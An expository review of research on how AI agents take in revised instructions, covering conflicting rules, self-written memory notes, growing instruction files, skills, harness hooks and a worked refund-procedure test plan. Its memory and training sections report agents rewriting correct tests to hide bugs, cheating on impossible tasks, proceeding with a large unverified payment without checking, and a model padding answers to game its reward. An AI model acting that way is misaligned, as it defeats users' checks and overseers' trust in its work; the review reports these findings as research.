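People who update a procedure often add the new rule and leave the old one in place. Suppose the shop with the refund procedure stops offering store credit. Someone writes "don't offer store credit" at the bottom but forgets to delete step 3, which tells the agent to offer it.

OpenAI's principle that later instructions replace earlier ones applies to separate messages, but a harness usually delivers an instruction file within a single message. Mu and colleagues note that the right way for a model to handle a conflict within one message is not well defined. In Laddha and colleagues' experiment, models followed the first of two conflicting lines in the same message 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and whether reasoning was on. When the lines were in separate messages, models followed the first 23% to 63% of the time.

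If a user sees a correction work in chat and copies it to the end of a file, the model may therefore still follow the old rule above it in the next session. In chat, the correction arrives as a later message, and in Canaverde and colleagues' long conversations, models at first followed a replacement rule as well as they had followed the original.

This prediction is uncertain for current commercial agents. Laddha and colleagues tested only open-weight models. They compared a user's instruction with a note labelled as saved from an earlier session, and neither was worded as a replacement for the other. A real update often contains words such as "from now on" or "instead of". Stating the priority helps larger models. When each instruction carried a priority number, Qwen3.5-122B followed the stated order in 76% of replies without reasoning and 95% with it. The smallest models followed it only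 about half the time.

A small case in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) also suggests that position or wording matters. An agent's prompt firmly told it to read a reference file, and it timed out on four tests where it had no tools to do so. An automatic prompt optimiser added an exception below the old instruction, which fixed two of the four. The optimiser then moved the exception to the top and stated that it overrode the old instruction, and all four passed. The paper says the first edit didn't fully work because the agent started its tool call before it reached the exception, which can't be literally true, since a model receives the whole prompt before it produces its first token. The second edit changed both the position and the wording, so either could have made the difference.

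The same uncertainty applies to Xu and Wu's sentence stating which source should win. Both harnesses put the user's personal file, which held that sentence, before the project's file, which held the stale rules, in the same message. Xu and Wu tested no other position, so their results can't separate the effect of the sentence's position from the effect of its wording. McMillan's contradicting rule was indirect and in a separate file, and it had no detectable effect on the marker.

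These experiments mostly used short, separate rules, so they don't show what happens when a prompt contains both the old and new versions of a long procedure. An agent might follow the new version for some steps and the old one for others. It also might not mention the conflict. In Laddha and colleagues' tests with two conflicting instructions, no model pointed out the conflict or hedged in more than 2.9% of its replies.

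## What happens when procedures are rewritten again and again

People rarely update a procedure only once. Each new mistake prompts another line, and after a few months an instruction file combines edits by several people and agents. Some researchers treat this repeated editing as a way for agents to learn from experience, and it has produced large gains on benchmarks. But agents often write notes that apply too widely, and files grow because few people delete a rule once they have forgotten the reason for it.

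### How an agent learns by writing

Reflexion, a method from 2023, had an agent write down what went wrong after a failed attempt and read this reflection before trying again. Later systems kept such lessons for other tasks. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) describes two from 2025. Dynamic Cheatsheet revises its whole list of advice in every round and drops what looks obsolete. ACE adds separate items, counts how often each one helped or hurt, and removes duplicates. GEPA, also from 2025, uses a model's comments on earlier runs to rewrite whole prompts.

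These systems differ in detail but share a loop.

1. The agent works on a task, and the harness records its messages, tool calls and results.
2. A model reviews the record together with any feedback, such as a score, a failed test or a user's correction.
3. The model adds a note, changes an old one or deletes one.
4. For a later task, the harness loads the notes into the context window, either all of them or only those from the most similar past tasks.

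The weights stay the same throughout, so a note from step 3 has to get through the same stages as a rule a person wrote.

In *Memp*, Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured how much such notes help. They gave three models stored solutions to earlier tasks, plus general scripts that a model had written from those solutions. The models then did household tasks in a text-based simulation and planned trips.

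| Measure | GPT-4o, without and with memory | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks completed | 42.1%, 77.9% | 35.0%, 74.7% | 41.3%, 77.2% |
| Steps per household task | 23.8, 15.0 | 24.1, 15.8 | 21.4, 15.3 |
| Trip plans, common-sense score | 71.9, 79.9 | 63.5, 65.5 | 56.6, 63.8 |
| Trip plans, score on the user's requirements | 12.9, 9.8 | 33.1, 30.1 | 7.3, 14.2 |

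With memory, all three models completed far more household tasks, and in fewer steps. But in the last row, GPT-4o and Claude did worse with memory on the user's explicit requirements, such as a budget. This contradicts Fang and colleagues' claim that every kind of memory was better than none on both benchmarks.

The stored solutions in this experiment were also known to be correct. An agent that has to judge its own work may store mistakes, and the medical-records agent described earlier got worse when it stored everything it did. The table therefore shows how much good examples help more than it shows how well an agent can produce them.

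### Karpathy's proposal and Patel's objection

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed in 2025 that models should routinely learn this way. He called the idea "system prompt learning" in a post that *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) quotes. He argued that initial training gives a model knowledge and fine-tuning gives it habits, but that people also learn by remembering explicit lessons, such as which approach to try on a certain kind of problem. A model could write such lessons into its own system prompt. Karpathy expected this to need less data than reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, because a written review contains much more information than a single reward number.

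Karpathy presented this as an open research problem. The unanswered questions included how the edits should work and how knowledge would gradually move from the text into the weights, as seems to happen in people. Under his proposal, a habit would therefore not necessarily stay in the prompt. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "the year of agents" would more likely take a decade (Willison, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*).

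Patel (2025) had already argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that editing a prompt is no substitute for learning on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast with language models, for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He found that adjusting the system prompt produced nothing close to the improvement he saw in human employees. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next beginner, who could not learn to play from them however good they became.

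The analogy works best for skills that are hard to put into words, such as an editor's sense of what an audience will like. But a new employee could follow "Get approval before deleting" from a note on the first day. Another of Patel's examples is closer to a procedural update. Claude Code would often undo an improvement it had worked out with Patel, because the summary written at compaction left out the reason for it.

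Patel has since changed his forecasts but not this argument. In August 2026, he repeated in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that AI can't do whole jobs as well as people if it can only write text files between sessions. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because AI will speed up AI research. Eleven days later, he still maintained in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that models are less productive because of the learning abilities they lack.

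*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) partly supports Patel's concern about what notes leave out. It compared memory systems on requests that never mentioned the relevant memory. A system that stored short, separate facts did best when a user had stated a rule once in passing. When the user had instead shown a convention or procedure four to six times without stating it, the short notes lost the form of what was shown, and the system did worse than one that kept summaries and some of the original text.

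The system with summaries had a different weakness. In one scenario, a user mentioned that every public entry point to a program must limit how often people can call it, and later asked for a password-reset function. The system found the relevant rule in all 20 scenarios the researchers checked, but the model didn't reliably act on it. Displaying the retrieved rule more prominently closed most of the gap.

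### Rules compared with records of past corrections

The wording of a note may matter as well as its prominence. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) tested this with agents for financial analysis and customer support. A user corrected the agent while it worked on one company, and the researchers later checked whether it applied the correction to another. They ran 71 scenarios five times each with Claude Opus 4.7 and scored the results with a judge model and some automatic checks.

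| What the memory added | Compliance | Tokens added per request |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | None |
| Facts, stored by a product called Mem0 | 12% | 25 |
| Step-by-step procedures, in an adapted version of Memp | 49% | 1,545 |
| Pieces of past sessions | 55% | 1,705 |
| Linked records of past sessions and corrections | 70% | 1,651 |
| The same records, plus rules written from failed tool calls | 82% | 1,641 |
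| Short rules, supplied when they apply | 95% | 159 |

Vahdat and Vaezipoor conclude that agents follow directives more consistently than descriptions of past corrections. In the version that scored 82%, the agent had both. It followed the directives reliably but often ignored the users' original corrections.

The table doesn't show that wording made the difference, because each version changed several things at once. The last version also settled conflicts between users and supplied each rule at the point in the task where it applied. The same team built the benchmark, most of the competing systems and the scoring rules. Another of the team's tests comes closer to isolating the effect of the rules. Across 54 scenarios, the agent complied 69% of the time with the whole original conversation in its context window, and 90% of the time when the compiled rules were added. Some of that gain came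 from lessons the users had never stated, which the system inferred from failed tool calls.

Memory also made the agent worse in some scenarios. With each of the four versions that scored between 55% and 82% (one, at 63%, is not in the table), the agent failed at least one scenario that it passed without memory. One scenario tested whether the agent would apply a rule to a case it didn't fit. The agent passed it every time without memory, but its score fell to 40% with pieces of past sessions and to zero with the other three versions. The final version avoided this problem.

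### Notes that apply too widely

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of spread in notes that agents write for themselves. An agent doing a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, asked the user for confirmation. The user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent saved a note. In a new session with that note loaded, the agent faced a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Asking the user or running an available check would have revealed a problem.

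Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 went ahead unchecked in under 1% of runs. With the notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The chores all involved code, but the notes affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks.

One reason is that the notes left out the situation in which the user had spoken. In one note, Sonnet wrote that the user didn't want to confirm actions such as deletions, and ended with "Just proceed." A model judged 93% of 599 such notes to be broader than the user's instruction. Suppose acting without asking is right only in the original situation, c₀, and the agent follows the note exactly. Omitting that condition from the note makes the agent act without asking everywhere, which raises its rate of harmful actions from zero to P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that a new situation x differs from c₀.

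More careful notes would not fully solve this. When Liang and colleagues loaded the transcript of the chore instead of a note, the two models still acted unchecked in 10% to 60% of runs. A transcript leaves nothing out, so in those runs the agents themselves applied the permission too widely. Agents did not consistently act unsafely more often when a note was judged broader, so reading the notes is not enough to find the dangerous ones.

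Procedures, like permissions, spread to cases they were not written for. In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions repairing outdated tests, where changing the test was the right fix, and kept notes. They were then given 50 cases in which the test was correct and the program it checked was broken, for example because it gave an unknown user administrator rights. In 82% of runs with its notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% of runs without memory. On a separate benchmark of impossible coding tasks, notes of this kind raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating from 29% to 74%, but the stronger Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%.

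These results show that a single self-written note can change behaviour a great deal. The rates don't measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the high-stakes scenarios to reveal harm, loaded the note in every session and mostly tested Claude models. The notes about confirmation may have had such a strong effect because, unlike McMillan's marker rule, they removed a step from the work.

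### Why instruction files keep growing

Instruction files also tend to grow as they are updated. Chakrabarti tracked 247,694 individual rules through the recorded history of instruction files in 1,867 public projects, following each rule from its first appearance until it disappeared or the record ended. On average, the number of rules in a file more than tripled over its life, growing by 226%. Outside large rewrites, each saved change added a net 4.7 rules. The median file ended with 39 rules, and a tenth of files had 131 or more.

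The average overstates how much a typical file grows. According to a table in the paper's appendix, the median file with more than one version grew by only about 19%, so a minority of files must account for much of the average. About 64% of projects with several versions gained rules, and 27% lost some. Many files hardly change. In a separate sample of 1,000 projects, *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that 40.4% of the files analysed had only one recorded modification.

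Chakrabarti found that 67.2% of rule disappearances happened in mass rewrites, defined as saved changes that remove at least three quarters of a file's rules. In 52 files with enough history before and after, such a rewrite cut the median number of rules by 73%. The files then grew by 4.8% per change, compared with 2.8% before the rewrite. Some of the new rules restated old ones. Among all added rules that restated an earlier one, a rewrite had removed the original in 60% of cases.

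Rules became less likely to be deleted individually as they aged. Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why a rule is there. Adding a rule is easy, but deleting one safely requires knowing what would go wrong without it. Removing one rule at a time as a test may not reveal this. If two rules prevent the same mistake, removing either one alone does no harm, but removing both brings the mistake back. In the worst case, a maintainer would have to test every combination of rules, and 39 rules have about 550 billion combinations.

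The model behind this explanation assumes that someone deletes a rule only if they still know the reason for it and can see that it no longer helps. The chance of deletion at age a, measured in saved changes to the file, is then:

h(a) = s · e^(−ba)

Here s is the chance that a rule is unnecessary, and b is the rate at which people forget reasons. Chakrabarti's estimates are s = 0.072 and b = 0.222, so people forget half of the remaining reasons about every three changes. The chance that a rule is deleted is 5.8% at the first change after it appears, 0.8% at the tenth and less than 0.1% at the twentieth.

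These chances shrink so quickly that their sum stays finite, and many rules escape deletion forever. The share that survives is the product of the chances of surviving each change:

S = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3)) × …

With these estimates, S is 74.5%, so if each change adds four rules, about three stay permanently. The file keeps growing at that rate even if the agent's work never changes.

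The estimate that 74.5% of rules are never deleted is an extrapolation, since nobody has watched a file for long enough to count them. It also leaves out mass rewrites, which remove about twice as many rules as individual deletions do, so far fewer rules may last in practice.

The evidence for forgetting is also weaker than the evidence for growth. Even without forgetting, deletion would become rarer as rules age if people quickly removed bad rules and kept good ones. Chakrabarti rejects this explanation because its curve fitted the data much worse, with a score of −0.48 against 0.82 for forgetting, where 1 is a perfect fit. But a second method of estimation, reported in the appendix, gave scores of 0.54 and 0.66, a much less decisive difference. Better support for forgetting is that a rule's author was 1.33 times as likely to delete it as other people were, as one would expect if authors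 remember their reasons longer.

When a project has several instruction files, editing one can also make it inconsistent with the others. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic in different files of the same project, and 16.1% of the pairs gave different guidance. In Dawarich, a location-tracking application, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md specified different tools for checking formatting.

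### Recording the reason for a rule

If forgotten reasons cause the growth, writing the reasons down should slow it. Only 0.9% of the rules in Chakrabarti's sample contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that". Files with at least one such phrase had 33% fewer mass rewrites than similar files without one, but this may be because careful maintainers are more likely to write reasons.

To test the idea, Chakrabarti took tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of checkable format requirements, and hid the requirements. In each round, one model answered the task with the current prompt, and a program checked two of the hidden requirements. A second model, the maintainer, was told of any failure only in vague terms, such as "the response has the wrong number of sentences", and could add rules to the prompt or delete them. Each round used a new maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds. In one condition,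 the maintainer also attached a comment to each rule, giving the failure that prompted it, the guess it was testing and the guesses already ruled out. Later maintainers could read these comments, but the model doing the task could not.

After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, the results were as follows. The original benchmark prompts had 2.2 rules on average.

| Condition | Rules at the end | Excess over the original prompt | Hidden requirements met |
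|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments unrelated to the task | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Comments recording the reason | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

Comments that included reasons eliminated nearly all of the excess, but the responses met no more of the requirements. With both kinds of prompt, the share of requirements met roughly doubled from a starting level of 22–24%, but remained far below the 85.6% achieved with the benchmark's own instructions. The maintainers were much worse at working out the rules from vague feedback than the answering model was at following the right ones.

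These prompts were tiny, so the extra rules had little chance to do harm. Keeping the file short might matter more when it has dozens of rules, because adding rules can make an agent less likely to follow the others. The main result also comes from a single run, and Chakrabarti chose the comment format after several others had failed, which may make the format look better than it is. In a smaller test, free-form comments lost almost all of the benefit.

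Stronger maintainer models wrote longer prompts. After 15 rounds without comments, the excess length was 68% with Claude Haiku 4.5, 207% with Sonnet 5 and 572% with Opus 5. Comments reduced the excess for all three. With Opus 5, they also raised the share of requirements met by about 8 percentage points, although the margin of error was nearly as large.

Another experiment compared this approach with adapted versions of ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet. It used hidden requirements from real users' requests and from programming tasks, with six rounds on 32 tasks of each kind. A model judged the results.

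| Way of maintaining the prompt | User requests: excess size | User requests: requirements met | Programming: excess size | Programming: requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 38.5% | 42.7% | 1.7% | 34.4% |
| ACE | 95.7% | 40.9% | 29.9% | 28.3% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 305.7% | 48.8% | 101.0% | 33.2% |
| Comments with reasons | 14.5% | 47.8% | −32.7% | 35.7% |

Comments again produced the shortest prompts, but Dynamic Cheatsheet met slightly more of the user requirements with a prompt more than three times as long, so shorter prompts aren't necessarily better.

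Chakrabarti also had a model shorten 11 real instruction files, with or without comments reconstructed from each project's history. Agents satisfied 44.2% of the applicable rules when using the files shortened with comments, and 37.6% when using those shortened without. The paper reports this as a 17.7% relative improvement, but the gain over the original files (42.1%) was only about 2 points. The developers' own rewrites had cut these files from an average of 111 rules to 27. Agents using those rewrites satisfied 37.5% of the rules, even though the researchers scored only rules that the developers had kept.

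Reasons seem to help whoever edits the file more than the agent that follows it. When Chakrabarti also showed the comments to the model doing the task, the prompts ended up larger and the model met no more requirements. Vahdat and Vaezipoor also found that adding a one-sentence reason to each rule left compliance the same or slightly lower on every model they tested. They suggest that a model given a reason sometimes uses it to decide that the rule doesn't apply.

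### Why average gains do not make a single update reliable

A method can raise an agent's average score while many of its individual edits fail. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a set of notes turns 30 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. The average rises by 20 points, but the agent gets worse for someone who only needs one of those 10 tasks. The trip planners in *Memp* produced more sensible plans on average, but GPT-4o and Claude did worse on what the user had asked for.

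The best system in *Decision Context* averaged 95% and complied fully in 65 of the 71 scenarios. In two of the other six, it scored zero in all five runs. A user who had made one of those two corrections would have seen it fail every time, and could not have predicted this from the average.

Learning loops also get many attempts and feedback when an edit fails, while a person who adds a line to CLAUDE.md often makes one edit and has no test for it. In one of Chakrabarti's tasks, a haiku about Ireland had to contain a certain letter a certain number of times, and the maintainers knew neither the letter nor the number. By the fourteenth round they had tried and rejected 6, 7, 10 and 15 uses of the letter "e". The prompt now required exactly 8, although according to the latest comment a response with 8 had already failed.

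## What makes an update more dependable

Rewording a new rule after an agent breaks it, as people usually do, helps only if the wording caused the failure. The table lists a remedy for each kind of failure.

| What went wrong | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The text never reached the model | Repair the loading and confirm it in a new session | None, but each way of starting the agent needs its own check |
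| The rule was far from the action, or older behaviour outweighed it | Repeat the rule next to the request or decision | A person or the harness has to supply it every time |
| The prompt holds too many rules | Load a procedure only when it applies | The agent may not open it |
| The agent made an error it could have seen | Have the agent or a separate reviewer check the result | More model calls, and the check comes after the action |
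| Even one violation is too many | External check | Covers only what code can recognise |
| The model follows written rules poorly in general | Train the model or switch to a better one | Needs a lot of data and access to the weights |

### Placing the rule next to the decision

Agents in *Experience Rot* followed an instruction to check the documentation far more often when the instruction came with the request than when it was in the system prompt. The harness can add a standing rule to every request so that the user doesn't have to retype it. In Claude Code, a hook can do this. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in a session, and according to Anthropic's guide, if it runs when the user sends a message, the text it prints is added to the model's input. A hook can also run after each compaction to restore a rule that existed only in the chat.

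Claude Code can also tie a rule to part of a project, such as the files in one folder. The rule loads when the agent reads a matching file, usually shortly before the edit it governs. Anthropic notes that only reading triggers the rule, so an agent that creates a new file without opening an existing one in that folder may never receive it.

These methods only change when the model receives the text, and the model can still fail to follow it. A harness that attaches twenty reminders to every message also recreates the long list of rules that caused the original problem.

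### Loading only the procedure that applies

A long procedure in the prompt takes up space in every session, although most sessions don't need it. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) therefore recommends moving procedures out of CLAUDE.md and into skills, and OpenAI's *Best practices* gives similar advice for Codex. At the start of a session, the model receives only each skill's name and a short description, and it has to open a file to read the procedure. This shortens the prompt, but the update can now also fail because the model doesn't open the file.

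Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, measured how often agents open the skills they need. They gave three open-weight models 82 tasks with the relevant skills installed, then added up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. The agents opened 73.6% of the relevant skills when there were no irrelevant ones, 53.3% when there were 100, and 27.4% when there were 1,000. In about half of the runs with 1,000, they opened no skills. They rarely opened a wrong one instead.

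Task success fell less, from 51.6% to 38.6%, because the models could solve some tasks without the skill. In a smaller test, the share of relevant skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%, while its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. Someone who looked only at the success rate would hardly notice that the agent was no longer opening most of the relevant skills.

Agents missed relevant skills mainly because the descriptions of irrelevant ones competed for their attention, not because the list was long. In a test on ten tasks with 1,000 irrelevant skills, agents opened 18.6% of the relevant ones. When the researchers replaced the text about the irrelevant skills with placeholders of about the same length, the figure rose to 63.9%. Telling the agents to consider skills before starting raised it from 18.6% to only 44.6%.

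Choosing skills in a separate step worked better. When the same models only had to pick skills from the full list, they found 73.9% of the relevant ones among 1,000 others. Passing that selection to the working agent brought task success back to 51.6% and cut the average run from about 2 million tokens to 550,000. The extra step typically added a 19-second delay. The selection can also leave out a skill that the agent needs later. On average, only 1.78 of a task's 2.52 relevant skills reached the agent.

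An agent that opens a skill may still not follow it. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 177 tasks and scored only requirements that a strong model would not meet without the skill. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened the right skill in 97% of runs but met only 62.5% of the requirements, weighted by importance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened it in 32% of runs and met 59% when it did. A clearer description might help DeepSeek open the skill more often, but GPT-5.5's problem is carrying out the steps. GPT-5.5 did worse in a different harness, Codex, where it opened skills just as often but met only 49% of the requirements.

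Retrieving a skill can make an agent perform worse. In *Skill Following* (2026), it lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate by 15.9 percentage points. Retrieving meaningless filler lowered it by 10.2 points, which suggests that much of the loss came from retrieval itself rather than bad advice in the skill.

A short rule that applies in every session is safer in a file that always loads than in a skill, which the agent may not open. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports a test using documentation for Next.js, the company's web framework. The agent did not open the skill in 56% of cases, and an index kept permanently in AGENTS.md did better. If a long procedure has to be a skill, a user can start it with a slash command so that loading doesn't depend on the model's choice.

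### Checking the result

In *Experience Rot*, telling agents to read back what they had stored also helped a great deal, though it required more model calls. OpenAI recommends asking Codex to run the relevant tests and review its own changes, and describing in AGENTS.md what finished work looks like. Such checks can catch a wrong result, but they often miss a breach of procedure, such as issuing a correct refund without the customer's consent.

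A separate reviewer can check an agent's work for broken rules as well as bugs. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of a model that reviews proposed code changes. The model reported 98% of the violations it was supposed to find when it had the project's rules, compared with 58.3% without them. This shows that the reviewer uses the rules it receives. The post mentions harmless test cases but gives no results for them, so there is little evidence about false alarms. Review also happens after the work is done, which is fine for draft code but too late to stop an agent from deleting an inbox.

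### Checks outside the model

The companies that make these agents advise against relying on the prompt when a single violation would be serious. Anthropic writes that "an instruction is the wrong tool" for something that must never happen, and recommends hooks and permission settings. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, likewise recommends configuration and command rules for firm limits, and instruction files and skills for behaviour and style. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and runs in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files it can touch. A separate approval policy determines when it must stop and ask.

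A Claude Code hook can check every tool call before it runs. The harness passes the call's details to a script. If the script exits with code 2, the harness cancels the call and sends the script's error message to the model. The script can also make the harness ask the user, which would enforce a rule like Yue's.

A hook can still fail if its script is flawed. The action goes ahead if the script ends with any error code other than the one that blocks it, so a check that crashes may block nothing. Two examples in Anthropic's guide also have gaps. One blocks commands that contain "drop table", which deletes a database table, but the search is case-sensitive and would miss the more common "DROP TABLE". The other stops the agent's editing tools from changing protected files, but a shell command could still overwrite them.

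*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) generates such checks automatically. A language model splits an instruction file into rules and rewrites each one using the headings above it, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't apply to the whole project. An AI coding agent then writes a small program to check each rule. Some programs stop forbidden commands before they run. Others inspect the changed code and return a list of violations, which the agent has up to five rounds to fix.

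The test used 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, with GPT-5.2 as the agent's model.

| Result | Rules in the prompt only | Plus a model as critic | Plus generated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final changes without a detected violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Bugs fixed | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

The rise from 67.0% to 88.3% is large, but it partly measures how well the agent can satisfy the checks, because the agent had received feedback on what to correct from the same checks that scored its final changes. When people reviewed 384 violations that the checks had flagged in existing code, they judged only 83% to be real. The result is more convincing for commands, because a blocked command doesn't run. All the violations that remained with the checks in place concerned how the code was written.

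The critic's 50.3% is doubtful. For the critic's runs, the paper reports the same two numbers, 151 clean changes and an average of 1.01 violations, from both the generated checks and the critic itself. Two such different measures are unlikely to match exactly, so one pair may be a copying error. The gain in bugs fixed is also uncertain, because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the paper's three comparisons.

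Code can check a rule only if breaking it leaves a trace that a program can recognise. Many rules are partly checkable.

| Rule | What code can check |
|---|---|
| Never run a certain build command | The command, before it runs |
| Interface code must not import database code | The import lines in each file |
| Run the tests before saving a change | Whether the tests ran and passed, but not whether they cover the change |
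| Get a clear yes before a refund | Whether the customer pressed a button first, but not whether "I suppose so" means yes |
| Offer store credit without pressing | How often the words appear, but not the tone |
| Don't use another component's stored settings | Very little, because someone has to judge which component owns a setting |

In *ContextCov*, 93 of the 788 checks (12%) needed a language model's judgement. The share is probably higher for ordinary instruction files, because a model wrote the ones in this study from the projects' documentation and the settings of their existing code checkers. In the public projects that Voria and colleagues studied, more than half of the candidate instructions were too vague or left no trace in the saved files.

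Code also enforces a vague rule too literally. Sharma's system treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on three other package managers throughout the project, even if whoever wrote the rule meant only one folder. A check will also keep enforcing a stale rule until someone removes the check.

### Changing the model

Training that makes a model better at following written rules leaves the prompt as easy to edit as before, unlike training that replaces the written procedure altogether.

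*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) took the first approach, training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with reinforcement learning. For each training prompt, one model wrote a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about the response, such as whether hikes are listed in the requested order. A second model, trained on experts' judgements, answered the questions. A response earned a reward only if it met every criterion. Early in training, Maverick began to add sentences like "all instructions are followed", which raised its score without improving its answers. The researchers added a criterion against such sentences.

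On conversations with a system prompt, the share of responses that met the whole rubric rose from 42.4% to 51.5%. These rubrics had about ten criteria each, so if the criteria were independent, the rate of meeting each one rose from about 92% to about 93.5%. Across all three parts of the benchmark, the average rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. Giving partial credit for each criterion produced a lower average, 53.6%. The prompts were hard because the experts kept only those on which a model had failed.

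This training makes the model somewhat more likely to follow whatever the prompt contains, but it doesn't make any particular procedure permanent. Training the grading model alone took about 19,000 prompts, so most users will get this benefit only by switching to a newer model.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, stored procedures as changes to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They recorded the activations from successful and failed attempts at earlier tasks, or from useful and useless steps within a failed attempt. For a new task, their system finds similar earlier ones and calculates a direction, v, that leads from the failures towards the successes. It then adds this to the activation h at every token:

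h̃ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the change. The method doesn't change the weights or add text to the context window. The table shows average scores in four simulated environments, including household tasks and web shopping.

| Model | No memory | Written workflows | Changed activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3-4B | 22.6 | 32.7 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1 | 34.2 | 31.4 | 37.6 |
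| Qwen3-8B | 30.6 | 37.9 | 36.3 | 41.9 |

Written workflows did better than changed activations with all three models, and combining the two did best. Changing activations therefore looks more like a supplement to text than a replacement for it, at least for these small models.

In *TokMem*, Wu, Hao and Mou (2025) trained one new token for each procedure and left the rest of the model unchanged. When a request fits a procedure, the model produces the token, which steers the rest of its answer. After learning 1,000 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right token 97.5% of the time, while a text-search system found the right task 79.7% of the time. Llama's answers scored 64.8 for overlap with reference answers, compared with 61.6 for ordinary fine-tuning and 42.6 for retrieved examples. However, the researchers didn't compare the tokens with well-written instructions, and each task had 500 training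 examples.

Both methods lose most of the convenience of a text file. Changing a 30-day limit to 14 days takes seconds in a prompt, but it would require new examples of success and failure with changed activations, or new training data with a trained token. Nobody can read the activations or the token to check whether the old limit is still there. Both methods also require access to the model's internals and are specific to one model. Deleting a whole procedure is easier with *TokMem*, because each procedure has its own token.

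### A complete test of one update

Suppose the shop with the refund procedure wants its agent to stop suggesting store credit. An occasional lapse would do little harm, so a prompt edit is reasonable. The shop should still use a check in the harness to block any refund the customer hasn't consented to.

1. Write the rule. The shop replaces step 3 instead of adding a line below it. The new step reads "Don't bring up store credit. If the customer asks for it, offer it in place of a refund." The exception for damaged goods concerned only the old step, so the shop deletes it. It keeps a copy of the old prompt and fixes the pass marks before the first run.

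2. Confirm delivery. In a new session, the shop inspects the text that the harness sends to the model. For instruction files, Claude Code has a hook that logs which files load, when and why, and OpenAI suggests asking Codex to summarise its current instructions. Claude Code strips HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before the model receives it, so a test string inside a comment would seem to be missing even if the file had loaded.

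3. Try a few cases. Srikanth recommends one case that should trigger the rule, one safe counterexample and one unrelated case. Here these could be a customer who wants their money back, one who asks for store credit, and one who asks where a parcel is. This finds gross mistakes within minutes.

4. Run the full test. Each run is a new session with a different simulated customer, except that the old and new prompts get the same customers for comparison. As *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) points out, a failed run with new instructions doesn't show that the instructions caused the failure.

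| Prompt | Situation | Runs | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Customer wants a refund | 60 | Agent brings up credit in at most 2 |
| Old | The same 60 customers | 60 | None (comparison) |
| Old step 3 deleted, nothing added | 20 of the same customers | 20 | None (comparison) |
| New | Customer asks for credit | 60 | Agent fails to offer it in at most 2 |
| New | Unrelated request | 30 | Agent mentions credit in at most 1 |
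| New | Refund request after 30 turns about other orders | 60 | Agent brings up credit in at most 2 |

An agent that breaks the rule 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of passing one of the 60-run tests, and one that breaks it 10% of the time has about a 5% chance. In the last row, the shop forces a compaction in half the sessions. It also loads any notes the agent normally carries, since they may describe old refunds in which the agent offered credit. A program can search the replies for "store credit", but someone should also read a sample, because the agent may call the credit a voucher.

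5. Recheck the existing rules. The first two rows also show whether the agent still follows the other five steps. If it follows any step in at least seven fewer conversations with the new prompt than with the old one, the shop runs 60 more with each prompt to see whether the drop is real. This would catch a fall from 95% to 78% more than four times in five, but it would usually miss a fall to 90%.

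6. Decide. The shop keeps the edit if it meets every pass mark and no existing rule has a confirmed drop. Otherwise it goes back to the old prompt and looks at which part failed. If the agent offers credit even in short conversations, another line or a saved example may still tell it to. If it does so only in long ones, the harness can repeat the rule when a refund request arrives. If it refuses credit to customers who ask for it, the new step needs a clearer exception.

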